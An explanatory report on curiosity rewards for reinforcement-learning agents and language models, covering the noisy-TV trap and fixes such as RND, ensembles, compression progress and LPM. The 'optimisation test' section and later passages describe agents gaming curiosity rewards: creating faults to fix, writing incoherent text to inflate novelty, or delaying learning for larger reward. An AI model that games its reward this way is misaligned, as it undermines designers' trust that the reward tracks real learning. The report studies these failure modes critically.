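# Can formal complexity measures define safe curiosity for learning agents?

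## What is a curious agent, and when is its curiosity safe?

Artificial curiosity is a machine learning technique that rewards a program for finding things out, in addition to any reward for its assigned task. Researchers have built such programs since about 1990. The simplest ones earn reward for surprise, so they can end up watching static, because random noise never stops being surprising. Theorists have proposed rewarding structure or learning instead. Several proposals borrow from the mathematics of complexity, which measures the length of an object's shortest description, or how long a computer needs to produce the object from that description. It is far from clear that such a reward would be safe to maximise, or even what safety would mean for it.

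### The agent and its two rewards

Most work on the subject uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. The agent keeps an internal state and uses a rule called a policy to choose an action based on that state. The environment returns an observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to learn a policy that maximizes the expected sum of those numbers. Many agents also have a world model, which predicts the next observation from the present situation and the chosen action. An agent can use this model to try out a plan before acting. A curious agent also needs a world model, or something like it, because surprise and learning are only meaningful relative to a set of predictions.

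Trial and error works well when small changes in behaviour bring small changes in reward, but in many tasks they don't. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a maze that gives a reward only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it receives one. Researchers call such rewards sparse. An agent that scores zero on every attempt has no reward to learn from, so it can only keep trying until it reaches one by chance.

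An agent that acts at random needs a lot of luck to find a rare reward, as shown by a robot experiment that Oudeyer (2018) recounts in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The engineer wants the robot to push a ball that is out of reach, but the robot can use a joystick to steer a toy crane that can push it. Random motor commands rarely touch the joystick, so the reward is almost always zero. The experimenters instead let the robot set its own goals and spend its time on whichever one it was getting better at fastest, whether or not it involved the ball. The robot played with its hand, stumbled on the joystick, then on the crane, and within a few hours could move the ball. Oudeyer also warns that rewards can mislead an agent even when it does receive them. A baby who tries to shrink the distance between its hand and a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture will crawl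 to the foot of the furniture and stretch, when it first needs to go away and fetch a chair.

Training language models presents the same difficulty. A model typically gets zero reward for each fragment of text it writes and a single score at the end, for instance for a correct final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several recent methods that add a novelty bonus to make up for the missing rewards.

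The usual remedy, for robots and language models alike, is a second term in the reward. At each step the agent receives

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

The task reward comes from the environment or the designer. The agent gives itself the curiosity reward, which many papers call intrinsic reward, for what it observes or learns. The weight β ≥ 0 sets how much the curiosity reward counts. Designers mostly fix β by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

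Suppose a maze restarts whenever the agent reaches the exit, the best route takes 200 steps, and the exit gives 100 points. A perfect maze-runner averages half a point per step. Now suppose a screen of static near the entrance yields one point of curiosity reward per step forever, while the maze, once familiar, yields none. Running the maze then gives more reward than watching the screen only if β is below 0.5, and a designer can't pick such a value without already knowing how much curiosity reward the static yields. The designer can also shrink β over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this option and explains that a curiosity reward changes the problem the agent is solving and, if it persists, may pull the trained policy away from the best way of doing the task. A reward that faded by itself once there was nothing left to learn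 would be better than either fix.

### Surprise, measured in bits

To say when an agent has nothing left to learn, we need a unit for measuring its prediction errors. If a predictor gave probability *p* to a symbol that then appears, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome with probability 1/2, 10 bits for one with probability 1/1024, and zero for a certainty. The unit comes from data storage. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) explains that one can always build a code in which each outcome gets a codeword of about log₂ 1/*p* bits, so likely outcomes get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and the theory of curiosity uses prediction and compression interchangeably.

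If a predictor gives an outcome probability p, the outcome's surprisal is log₂(1/p) bits. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by probability, when the predictor has the true probabilities. No code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity uses fewer bits on average, and the best code averages within one bit of the entropy.

A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per flip. An agent that has never seen the coin and assumes even odds has an average prediction loss of 1 bit per flip. After a few hundred flips, it has learned the bias and its loss is close to 0.47 bits. The drop of 0.53 bits measures the ignorance that data removed. The remaining loss comes from the coin's randomness, so more observation can't reduce it. Researchers call the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the rest aleatoric uncertainty. With a fair coin and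 a predictor that starts at even odds, the removable part is zero from the start; *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses this case to argue that neither context nor training data can improve on a prediction of 50%. An agent rewarded for prediction error is rewarded for both kinds of uncertainty, so it comes to prefer static, which remains unpredictable however long the agent watches.

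"Removable by more data" leaves open where the data comes from, however. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance survives any amount of data from the usual source but disappears with a single sample from another. This matters a good deal for an agent that chooses its own observations. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a similar example. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. Playing keeps the display running but forgoes the inspection. An agent that plays can never rule out a later ring, however long the alarm stays silent.

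### A million zeros and a million coin flips

Entropy describes a source of symbols with known probabilities, so it is of little use for describing a single object, such as one particular book. Kolmogorov complexity does apply to single objects. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other.

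A program that prints a string of a million zeros needs the number one million and an instruction to print that many zeros. By Grünwald and Vitányi's bound, the number takes about 30 bits, and the instruction adds a fixed overhead. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it is in effect the command "print" followed by the whole record, about a million bits.

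Nearly all strings are like the second one. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short program that produces them. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that at least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of the strings of any given length have no description more than *c* bits shorter than the string. If *c* = 20, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

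Nobody can write a program that computes Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, reproduces the proof, which in outline runs like this. Suppose such a calculator existed. One could add a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is at least a billion bits. The combined program consists of the calculator, the loop and the number one billion, which takes some 30 bits to write down. So a string that needs a billion bits has come out of a program far shorter than that, which is a contradiction. (If the calculator itself were longer than a billion bits, a larger number would do the same job.)

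One can bound a string's complexity from above by running every program up to roughly the string's length for a limited time and keeping the shortest one that prints the string. With more time, the bound falls and eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. An ordinary file compressor gives a cruder upper bound, which can be far too high. For example, a short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but a standard compressor that looks for repeated patterns would barely shorten them. Vitányi therefore notes that practical estimates rest on the assumption that natural data contain no such hidden mathematical structure.

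Cryptography widens the gap between having a short program and looking predictable even further. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss generators that stretch a short secret key into a long output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell that output from coin flips without the key, although its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. For a real agent, noise therefore has to mean whatever the agent can't predict with its own computing power.

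Neither of the two strings of a million symbols would hold anyone's attention. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) makes the same point with a camera-equipped agent. The agent's observations soon become totally predictable if it stays in a dark room and never become predictable if it faces white noise. Schmidhuber calls both kinds of data boring. A reward for simplicity would send the agent to the dark room, and a reward for complexity would send it to the white noise.

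Aiming for medium complexity doesn't work either. Half a million zeros followed by half a million coin flips has a complexity of about 500,000 bits, halfway between the extremes, but is no more interesting than its two halves. A novel of the same length in bits might compress to a similar size. Complexity doesn't distinguish the two because it adds the bits that describe patterns to the bits that describe random details.

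*Causality in the human niche* (2025) reports a view from cognitive science that suggests one solution, which is that humans care more about how quickly their uncertainty falls than about the uncertainty itself. On that view, interest depends on the learner, so an arithmetic primer would interest a child but not a teacher who already knows the material. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, likewise treat interest as a relation between an object and a learner's current state. Compression progress and information gain take this approach by rewarding the change in the learner. Logical depth and effective complexity instead measure the object itself and are meant to separate its structure from its random details. Logical depth measures the computing time needed to produce the object, and effective complexity measures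 the length of a description of its regularities alone.

### Three tests for safe curiosity

Safe curiosity has no standard definition that we can use to judge these measures. The three tests below are this report's own way of dividing the question, and the literature does not use these names for them.

A reward passes the noise test if it dies out on what the agent cannot learn. A gambler who records every spin of a fair roulette wheel for twenty years, still eager for the next number, fails it. With the bent coin, the agent may earn reward while its prediction loss falls from 1 bit to 0.47, but should earn none after that. A reward for surprise can fail badly on the alarm machine, which displays random digits and colours. The agent knows the odds from the start, so it has nothing to discover from the display. Yet Viteri and colleagues prove that when the reward is −log₂ *p* for each observation,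 every optimal policy chooses to play and passes up the one fact worth having, however patient the agent is. Experimenters call the general problem the noisy TV, after the screen of static that traps curious agents in simulated mazes.

An agent passes the relevance test if it stays with matters people care about. A student with a chemistry exam on Friday who spends the week memorizing railway timetables fails it, even though every hour brought real learning. A reward that is completely immune to noise can still encourage learnable distractions like these. Schmidhuber assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. The ball-pushing robot gives this some support, but only because the experimenters set up the room so that the hand could move the joystick, the joystick moved the crane, and the crane moved the ball. If the joystick had only controlled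 a lamp, the same curiosity would have produced a robot skilled at operating the lamp. Finzi and colleagues call their own measure of learnable structure "agnostic" about whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

A measure of curiosity passes the optimisation test if the behaviour that scores highest on it is harmless. A mechanic who gets a bonus for every fault found and repaired might start loosening bolts at night. The faults and repairs would be real, and the bonus scheme would have looked fine until the mechanic realised he could create faults himself. The highest-scoring behaviour matters because stronger agents get closer to it, so good conduct by a weak agent is poor evidence about a strong one. A mild case has already appeared in language models. Yang and colleagues observe that when the bonus rewards improbable words, a model can inflate its novelty score by writing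 incoherent text. That is harmless, but an agent that can act in the world can create new things to learn in more ways, and some of the fastest would involve breaking something. Schmidhuber explicitly sets this risk aside when he argues for building curiosity in from the start, "ignoring the possibility that curiosity may actually be harmful".

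## Why do novelty-seeking agents get trapped by noise?

Simple novelty rewards favor observations that an agent has never seen or could not have predicted, and noise keeps producing them. How badly an agent gets stuck depends on the reward formula and the kind of noise. Some rewards fade when a screen shuffles ten familiar pictures but not when it never repeats a picture. Others fail only when the agent itself can change the picture.

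### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward is based on a count. An agent that has seen an observation n times receives 1/√n, so the hundredth sighting earns a tenth of what the first did. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so exact counts are useless for them. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced a substitute, the pseudo-count, which uses a model that gives every observation a probability. If one more sighting raises that probability from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is roughly ρ/(ρ′ − ρ), according to *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). An image whose probability rises from 1% to 1.1% counts as seen ten times and earns 1/√10, or about 0.32.

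On a TV with ten channels, this reward shrinks. After 1,000 random channel changes, the agent has seen each channel about 100 times, and another change earns it only 0.1. But even a tiny screen of static, with 200 black-or-white pixels, has 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures. The agent will practically never see the same one twice, so with an exact count it gets the full bonus every time.

A fading bonus can still distort an agent's choices. In the alarm machine described earlier, inspecting whether the alarm will ever ring replaces an active display with a blank one. The blank display repeats a single observation, so its bonus fades faster than that of the active display, which spreads the agent's visits over four observations. Viteri and colleagues prove that for one such count-based bonus, over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the total bonus skips the inspection.

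### Prediction error and the ten-channel TV

Many curious agents earn reward for prediction error instead. In its basic form the reward is the surprisal of what the agent sees next:

reward = −log₂ p(next observation | current observation, action)

Suppose a TV switches to one of ten equally likely channels whenever the agent presses a button. Once the agent has learned the odds, it gives each channel a probability of 1/10, so every press keeps producing a reward of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, forever. Agents usually discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by 0.99ᵏ, so 3.32 bits at every step add up to 3.32/(1 − 0.99), or about 332 bits.

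We can add a corridor next to the TV with nothing random in it, where each view earns 10 bits on the first look and the reward halves with each further look. A view can then never earn more than 20 bits in total, so the agent would need at least 17 views to match the TV. If walking takes no time, the agent earns the most by looking at each view twice, for 10 and 5 bits, and skipping the third look, which would earn only 2.5. It leaves the corridor partly learned and spends the rest of its time pressing the button.

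In practice, most programs predict a single picture instead of a probability for each possible one, and their reward is the squared distance between the predicted picture and the real one. Noise has the same effect here, because the best single guess for a random picture is the average of all the possible ones, and the real picture will keep differing from that average however long the agent trains.

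### Predicting only what the agent can influence

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to make an agent ignore such noise. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will go, so a reward for errors in predicting pixels would keep it watching, even though the leaves don't affect it.

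Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, first trains a network to work out which action the agent took from the pictures just before and just after it. To do this, the network boils each picture down to a list of numbers called features, written φ. Moving leaves give no clue to the agent's action, so training has no reason to preserve them in φ. A second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the agent earns its error:

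reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(next picture) − actual φ(next picture)‖²

where η is a fixed scale. Later papers often call these inverse dynamics features, or IDF. Pathak and colleagues tested the idea in a 3D maze by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while an agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

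However, the agent had no control over that noise. If a button changes the channel, a changed picture is the best evidence that the agent pressed it, so a network trained to identify the action has to encode something about the picture. The agent still can't predict which channel will come up, so the noise affects the reward again.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting at the far end from a goal worth one point. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never reached the goal in any trial, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both for agents with ICM features and for agents whose features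 came from a random, untrained network. When the experiment ran long enough, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

### Traps without a television

A novelty-seeking agent can get trapped even in a world without randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or an incomplete view of the situation has the same effect as randomness, because each keeps the agent's errors high. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but predicting where each one will land is so hard that the robot could go on shaking the bunch and never try another object.

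Burda and colleagues built a noise trap because they saw none in the games they tested. Some of the same researchers soon came across one in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on this game with a prediction-error reward. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Near a doorway, the agent therefore couldn't tell whether its next step would take it into the next room, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

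The ordinary rules of the game Bank Heist can trap a novelty-seeking agent. The player drives a getaway car through a maze of banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and comes back. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ICM agent drove in and out of the maze endlessly, dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of how well it explored.

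### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, avoids predicting the future altogether. The designer creates a neural network with random weights, the target, and never changes it. A second network learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation the agent meets, and its error is the reward:

reward = ‖predictor(observation) − target(observation)‖²

The target always gives the same answer for the same picture, so the answer has no randomness. The designer can also make the predictor large enough to copy the target, so that the model isn't too simple. The remaining error is mostly on observations unlike those the predictor has trained on, so RND is in effect a soft count of how often the agent has seen similar observations.

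Burda and colleagues report that RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 400 for the prediction-error agent and 4,753 for the average human. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these dangerous moments stayed novel because they remained rare in the agent's experience.

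RND's bonus for watching the ten-channel TV fades because the predictor soon learns the target's outputs for all ten pictures. A TV with an endless supply of pictures can still trap an RND agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame of the game with a photograph from a large collection. Both RND and ICM agents were vulnerable to this trap.

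*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares several of these rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black-or-white pixels. Each cell in the left half keeps the same picture, while cells in the right half show a new random picture on every visit. The agent's world model has to predict the picture from the cell's location, and the score is its average error on the left half after 35,000 steps. A model that guesses mid-grey for every pixel would score about 7.07.

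| What the agent earns reward for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the picture | 6.84 |
| Few visits to the cell | 5.59 |
| Nothing (random steps) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the cell's location | 2.22 |

The prediction-error agent learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. RND did almost as badly when it used the pictures, but slightly beat random steps when it used locations, which repeat. Only a designer who can already separate the useful part of an observation from the noise can apply that fix. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain, because this agent counted cells, so its bonus should have faded equally in both halves. Its results also varied more from run to run than those of any other method. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite earlier work in which counting reliably avoided noisy TVs in grid worlds,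 so the evidence on counts is mixed. Random steps did well partly because the grid has no walls, so an agent can easily wander into the learnable half.

### Two repairs and their costs

Pathak and colleagues proposed replacing the single predictor with a committee. Their agent trains five models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of its experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

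reward = average over the models of ‖model's prediction − mean prediction‖²

In unfamiliar places the models' predictions differ because each model generalises differently from its training data. On noise, their predictions all converge on the same average, so the disagreement disappears. With a fair coin scored 0 or 1, every model ends up predicting about 0.5. The squared prediction error stays at 0.25, while the variance between models trained on *n* flips is only about 0.25/*n*, or 0.0025 after 100 flips.

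The researchers tested this with pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by another image of a 0, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, disagreement was close to zero for both kinds of pair, but prediction error stayed high for the random ones. The disagreement agent also did better than the prediction-error agent in the maze with the TV.

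Training and running several models takes more computing power than using one. The agent may also abandon things that are difficult but learnable. Five weak models may all settle on the same poor guess about the bunch of keys, and the robot then moves on to something else. But their agreement doesn't mean the keys are unpredictable, and a better learner might have mastered them.

The other repair keeps a single network and subtracts the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call their version an aleatoric mapping agent, or AMA. Its network makes two predictions for every pixel, the value it expects and the variance it expects around that value. The reward is then

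reward = average over pixels of [(actual − predicted)² − η × predicted variance]

For each pixel, the network learns to predict the variance σ² by minimising (squared error)/(2σ²) + (λ/2) log σ². Raising σ² reduces the first term and increases the second. With λ = 1, the sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error, which is 0.25 for the fair coin. With η = 1, the reward is therefore 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

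In a grid world where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values, AMA agents explored almost as widely as they had without the noise. Ordinary prediction-error agents visited far fewer states. In Bank Heist, adding AMA to the ICM agent made the car cover more of the maze, but the agent scored poorly.

The same formula explains this repair's weakness. A pattern that the agent could learn, but hasn't yet, also produces large errors, and the network can label them as noise. The agent would then lose its reward for investigating a pattern it should learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean subtraction isn't guaranteed and that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent spends much of its time. The opposite mistake, rewarding noise, also occurs early in training. In a version of the digit test, Hou and colleagues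 found that AMA needed about 400 steps before its reward reached zero for both kinds of pair, and until then an agent would have preferred the random pairs.

Bhaskara and Wang subtract noise in a different way. A separate network, the critic, learns how much error will remain at each location after training, and the agent receives reward only for error above that amount. This reduced the error in their grid to 1.86, compared with 1.74 for an agent given the true noise level. They have so far tested the method only in that grid.

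### Where noise still traps agents

Neither repair has eliminated the problem. While testing a reward for learning progress, Hou and colleagues also ran several older methods on a simulated car on a hill and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each one covered. They then added an action that froze the car and filled its sensors with random numbers. The ICM agent's coverage fell from 91% to 13%, AMA's from 33% to 13%, RND's from 46% to 28%, and the ensemble's from 91% to 61%. Not all of this loss is due to attraction to the noise, because any agent that sometimes takes the extra action wastes steps while the car stands still, even if the noise earns it no reward.

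Ensemble methods did better in a grid-world comparison in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026). When the agent's own actions could trigger the noise, methods without an ensemble, including RND and ICM, fell to near-zero success on three tasks. Ordinary ensemble disagreement still succeeded, and so did the paper's own variant, which subtracts disagreement that earlier steps of the same plan already account for.

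Noise can also waste an agent's time without greatly reducing its success rate. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares RND with a method that trains the agent to reach a specified goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy TV, but its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent. Some rewards may avoid the trap entirely. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent whose reward depends on learned relations between observations over time reached every state of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. However, the test measured coverage, and an agent could linger at the noise and still reach every state.

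Language models choose their words partly at random, so a bonus for improbable words rewards noise that the model itself produces. *CDE* (2025) describes a training method that measures curiosity by the model's surprise at its own answer and caps the bonus at the size of the task reward divided by a constant κ. If a correct answer earns 1 point and κ is 2, the bonus can add at most half a point, however strange the answer. The cap also means that an answer scoring exactly zero gets no bonus, even though sparse rewards are the reason for adding one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) instead adds a penalty to keep a few extremely improbable words from dominating the curiosity reward.

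Both methods limit the reward for randomness, but neither limit depends on whether the model has learned anything. The methods also apply to the model's own words, so outside noise can't directly increase the bonus. That would change if designers rewarded an agent for surprising output from its tools. An agent with a command line could then print random numbers indefinitely, like the agent with the TV and remote control.

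## Does rewarding compression progress free an agent from noise?

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed rewarding an agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for surprise. In theory, the agent then soon stops getting rewards from noise, because its predictions of noise stop improving. But a working program can only estimate the improvement, and a poor estimate can make noise rewarding again.

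### Improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber's earlier design rewarded the controller, the part of the agent that chooses actions, for the world model's prediction errors, which made it vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem.

The new design added a confidence network, which learned how large the world model's error usually was in each situation. The agent's reward at each step was the drop in that expected error. If practice lowered the expected error from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward was 0.1, and if the expected error rose, the reward was negative. When the agent watches static, the expected error settles at a constant level and the reward falls to zero.

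Schmidhuber tested this in a simulated world with 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The error of the agent's model on the rule-based reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent concentrated on states where it could still improve. He compared the method only with random exploration, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error.

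### Saved bits

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber put the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has seen and done. A compressor looks for patterns that shorten this record, and a learning algorithm keeps improving the compressor. The reward is the number of bits that an improvement saves:

curiosity reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the whole record, p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after a round of learning, and C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to store h with compressor p.

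Both terms use the same record, so only a change in the compressor can produce a reward. If an agent instead compared the space needed to store the last minute of observations with the space needed for the minute before, it could collect a large reward by walking from a room full of static into a dark room, without learning anything.

Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it in few bits, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. Interestingness is the rate of change of compressibility. One of his examples is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that greatly shortens any record of falling apples. An observer who has fully learned the law still finds another falling apple beautiful in this sense, but no longer interesting.

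Flips of a fair coin are an example of noise. If a compressor starts out giving heads a probability of 90%, it uses 0.15 bits for each head and 3.32 bits for each tail. That averages about 1.74 bits per flip, so a record of 1,000 flips takes about 1,737 bits. When the compressor learns that the odds are even, the record shrinks to 1,000 bits and the agent receives a reward of about 737. After that it gets no more reward, because no compressor can average less than 1 bit per flip of a fair coin.

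Suppose a lamp flashes on and off in a pattern that repeats every eight flashes. A compressor that treats each flash as a coin flip needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 flashes. Once it finds the pattern, it needs only a few dozen: 8 for the pattern, about 10 for the number of flashes, and the rest for a short instruction to repeat. The agent gets a reward of more than 900 bits for this improvement, then loses interest in the lamp too.

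The reward for the coin depends on when the compressor learns. Correcting the same false belief saves about 74 bits after 100 flips and about 7,370 bits after 10,000. A slow learner therefore earns more from the same discovery than a fast one. An agent that could decide when to learn would have a reason to collect more data before learning, and a later section describes how it could do this with encrypted data.

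### Memorised noise and remembered coin flips

A compressor could also store a copy of the 1,000 coin flips and "predict" each of them perfectly. Encoding the record would then take zero bits, and the agent would earn 1,000 bits of reward for memorising noise. Schmidhuber (2010) prevents this in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* by including the compressor's own length in C. The copy takes about 1,000 bits, so the agent gains nothing by making it.

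Counting the compressor's length also removes small rewards for chance patterns. A fair coin can easily land heads 520 times in 1,000 flips. A compressor tuned to 52% heads would save about 1.2 bits on that record, but storing the tuned percentage to a useful precision takes about 5 bits.

An agent also stops earning reward on patterns that its compressor is too weak to find. Schmidhuber's example is π, whose digits look random to a learner that predicts each one from the last few. An agent with such a learner would give up on π just as it gives up on static. Schmidhuber accepts this because a limited learner has to direct its effort where it can make progress.

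He also describes a version of C that adds the logarithm of the compressor's running time to its length. Halving the running time is then worth as much as saving one bit, so an agent can earn reward for finding a faster way to reproduce a record it has already compressed.

However, even with an ideal compressor, an agent can get as much reward for remembering a coin flip as for learning a fact about its world. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two buttons. One reveals a hidden bit that determines which of two possible worlds the agent is in, and the other returns the result of a fair coin flip. Whichever button the agent presses first, every later observation repeats the bit from that first press.

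Pressing the left button produces the same kind of record whether it reveals the fact or flips the coin, so the compressor gives it the same score in both cases. If the score favours the left button, the agent presses the wrong button whenever the left one flips the coin, and likewise for the right. Viteri and colleagues prove that, under one of the two wirings, an agent can get the highest possible total reward without ever learning which world it is in. Other policies may get the same reward and press the informative button, and the proof no longer applies if the designer gives the compressor a description of the wiring.

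### Learning Progress Monitoring

Testing two compressors on an agent's whole record takes longer as the record grows. Schmidhuber's programs therefore used only parts of it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that measuring progress from a single item might require a full training run.

Hou and colleagues proposed an estimate that requires less computation in September 2025. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks, much like Schmidhuber's 1991 design.

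1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. When the real observation arrives, the agent calculates the mean squared error of the prediction and takes its logarithm.
2. The agent adds this log error, together with the observation and action, to a queue that holds only the most recent entries.
3. At regular intervals, the agent retrains the dynamics model on its stored experience. It also trains an error model on the queue. The errors in the queue came from the previous version of the dynamics model, so the error model learns how wrong that version would typically be.
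4. At each step, the agent subtracts the current model's log error from the error model's prediction. The difference is its reward.

In symbols,

reward = g(observation, action) − log(mean squared error of the current model)

where g is the error model. The agent gets no curiosity reward until the queue is full.

If the previous version would have had an error of 0.04 and the current one has an error of 0.01, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. On static, both versions have the same typical error, so the average reward is zero. The reward is slightly positive for a frame that happens to be easier to predict than usual and slightly negative for a harder one.

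Unlike Schmidhuber's formula, LPM tests the current model on a new observation instead of the whole record, and it only estimates how the previous model would have done. LPM doesn't count the size of the model, but testing on new observations gives some protection against memorised noise, since remembering old static doesn't help to predict the next frame.

Because the reward depends on the logarithm of the error, halving the error earns 0.69 whether it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001. An agent could therefore keep earning reward on a blank wall as long as its network keeps refining an almost perfect prediction. In practice, the reward stops when training levels off.

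### How LPM performed

Hou and colleagues first tried LPM on the test with predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits. LPM's reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps, compared with 400 for AMA. Until then, the reward was similar for both kinds, so it didn't steer the agent towards the predictable pairs either. At first, there is something to learn from the random pairs too, namely what the average of the digits 2 to 9 looks like.

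The next test was a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. The researchers ran it without noise, with a wall of static in the middle room, and with an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM agents visited an average of 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any rival. Hou and colleagues write that LPM came first in every version, but by their own figures another method, EDT, did better in the maze without noise. EDT rewards an agent for reaching places that take many steps to get to from those it has already visited. It covered 1,276 places, while LPM covered about 1,269, judging by its reported average over the three versions. LPM also covered more places with the noisy wall than without it, which is odd but may be due to chance, since there were only ten runs.

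In the test with the car on a hill, LPM lost less coverage to noise than the other methods did. EME, another method in the comparison, rewards differences between the current state and earlier ones.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| ICM features (IDF) | 90.9% | 12.8% |

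Without noise, all four other methods in the table covered more than LPM. With noise, LPM led the ensemble by 6 points, but its results varied by about 15 points over only five runs, so we can't be sure it is better. The large losses of EME and ICM are much harder to attribute to chance.

In Atari games, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. When the researchers added idle actions that showed random photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without the photographs, but its score fell to zero when they were added.

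LPM also started scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's curiosity reward behaved as a reward for learning should, fading as the agent ran out of new places and then jumping when it entered an unfamiliar region.

### Does the reward rise with learning?

Hou and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for LPM. They relate its reward to information gain, which measures how far the data move an agent's probabilities over possible models. They assume that each observation equals the model's prediction plus independent Gaussian noise, the kind that follows a bell curve, and then replace the usual formula for how well a model fits with one based on the logarithm of its error. Under these assumptions, they prove that

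reward ≥ information gain / c

where c is a positive constant, equal to half the number of observations in their main example. They also prove that, under a further technical condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain.

The inequality only sets a minimum for the reward, so it doesn't guarantee a monotone relationship, in which an agent never earns less for learning more. Suppose an agent has 1,000 observations and two candidate models, A and B, and A fits better. The reward in the theorem is the candidates' average log error, weighted by the agent's initial probabilities, minus A's log error.

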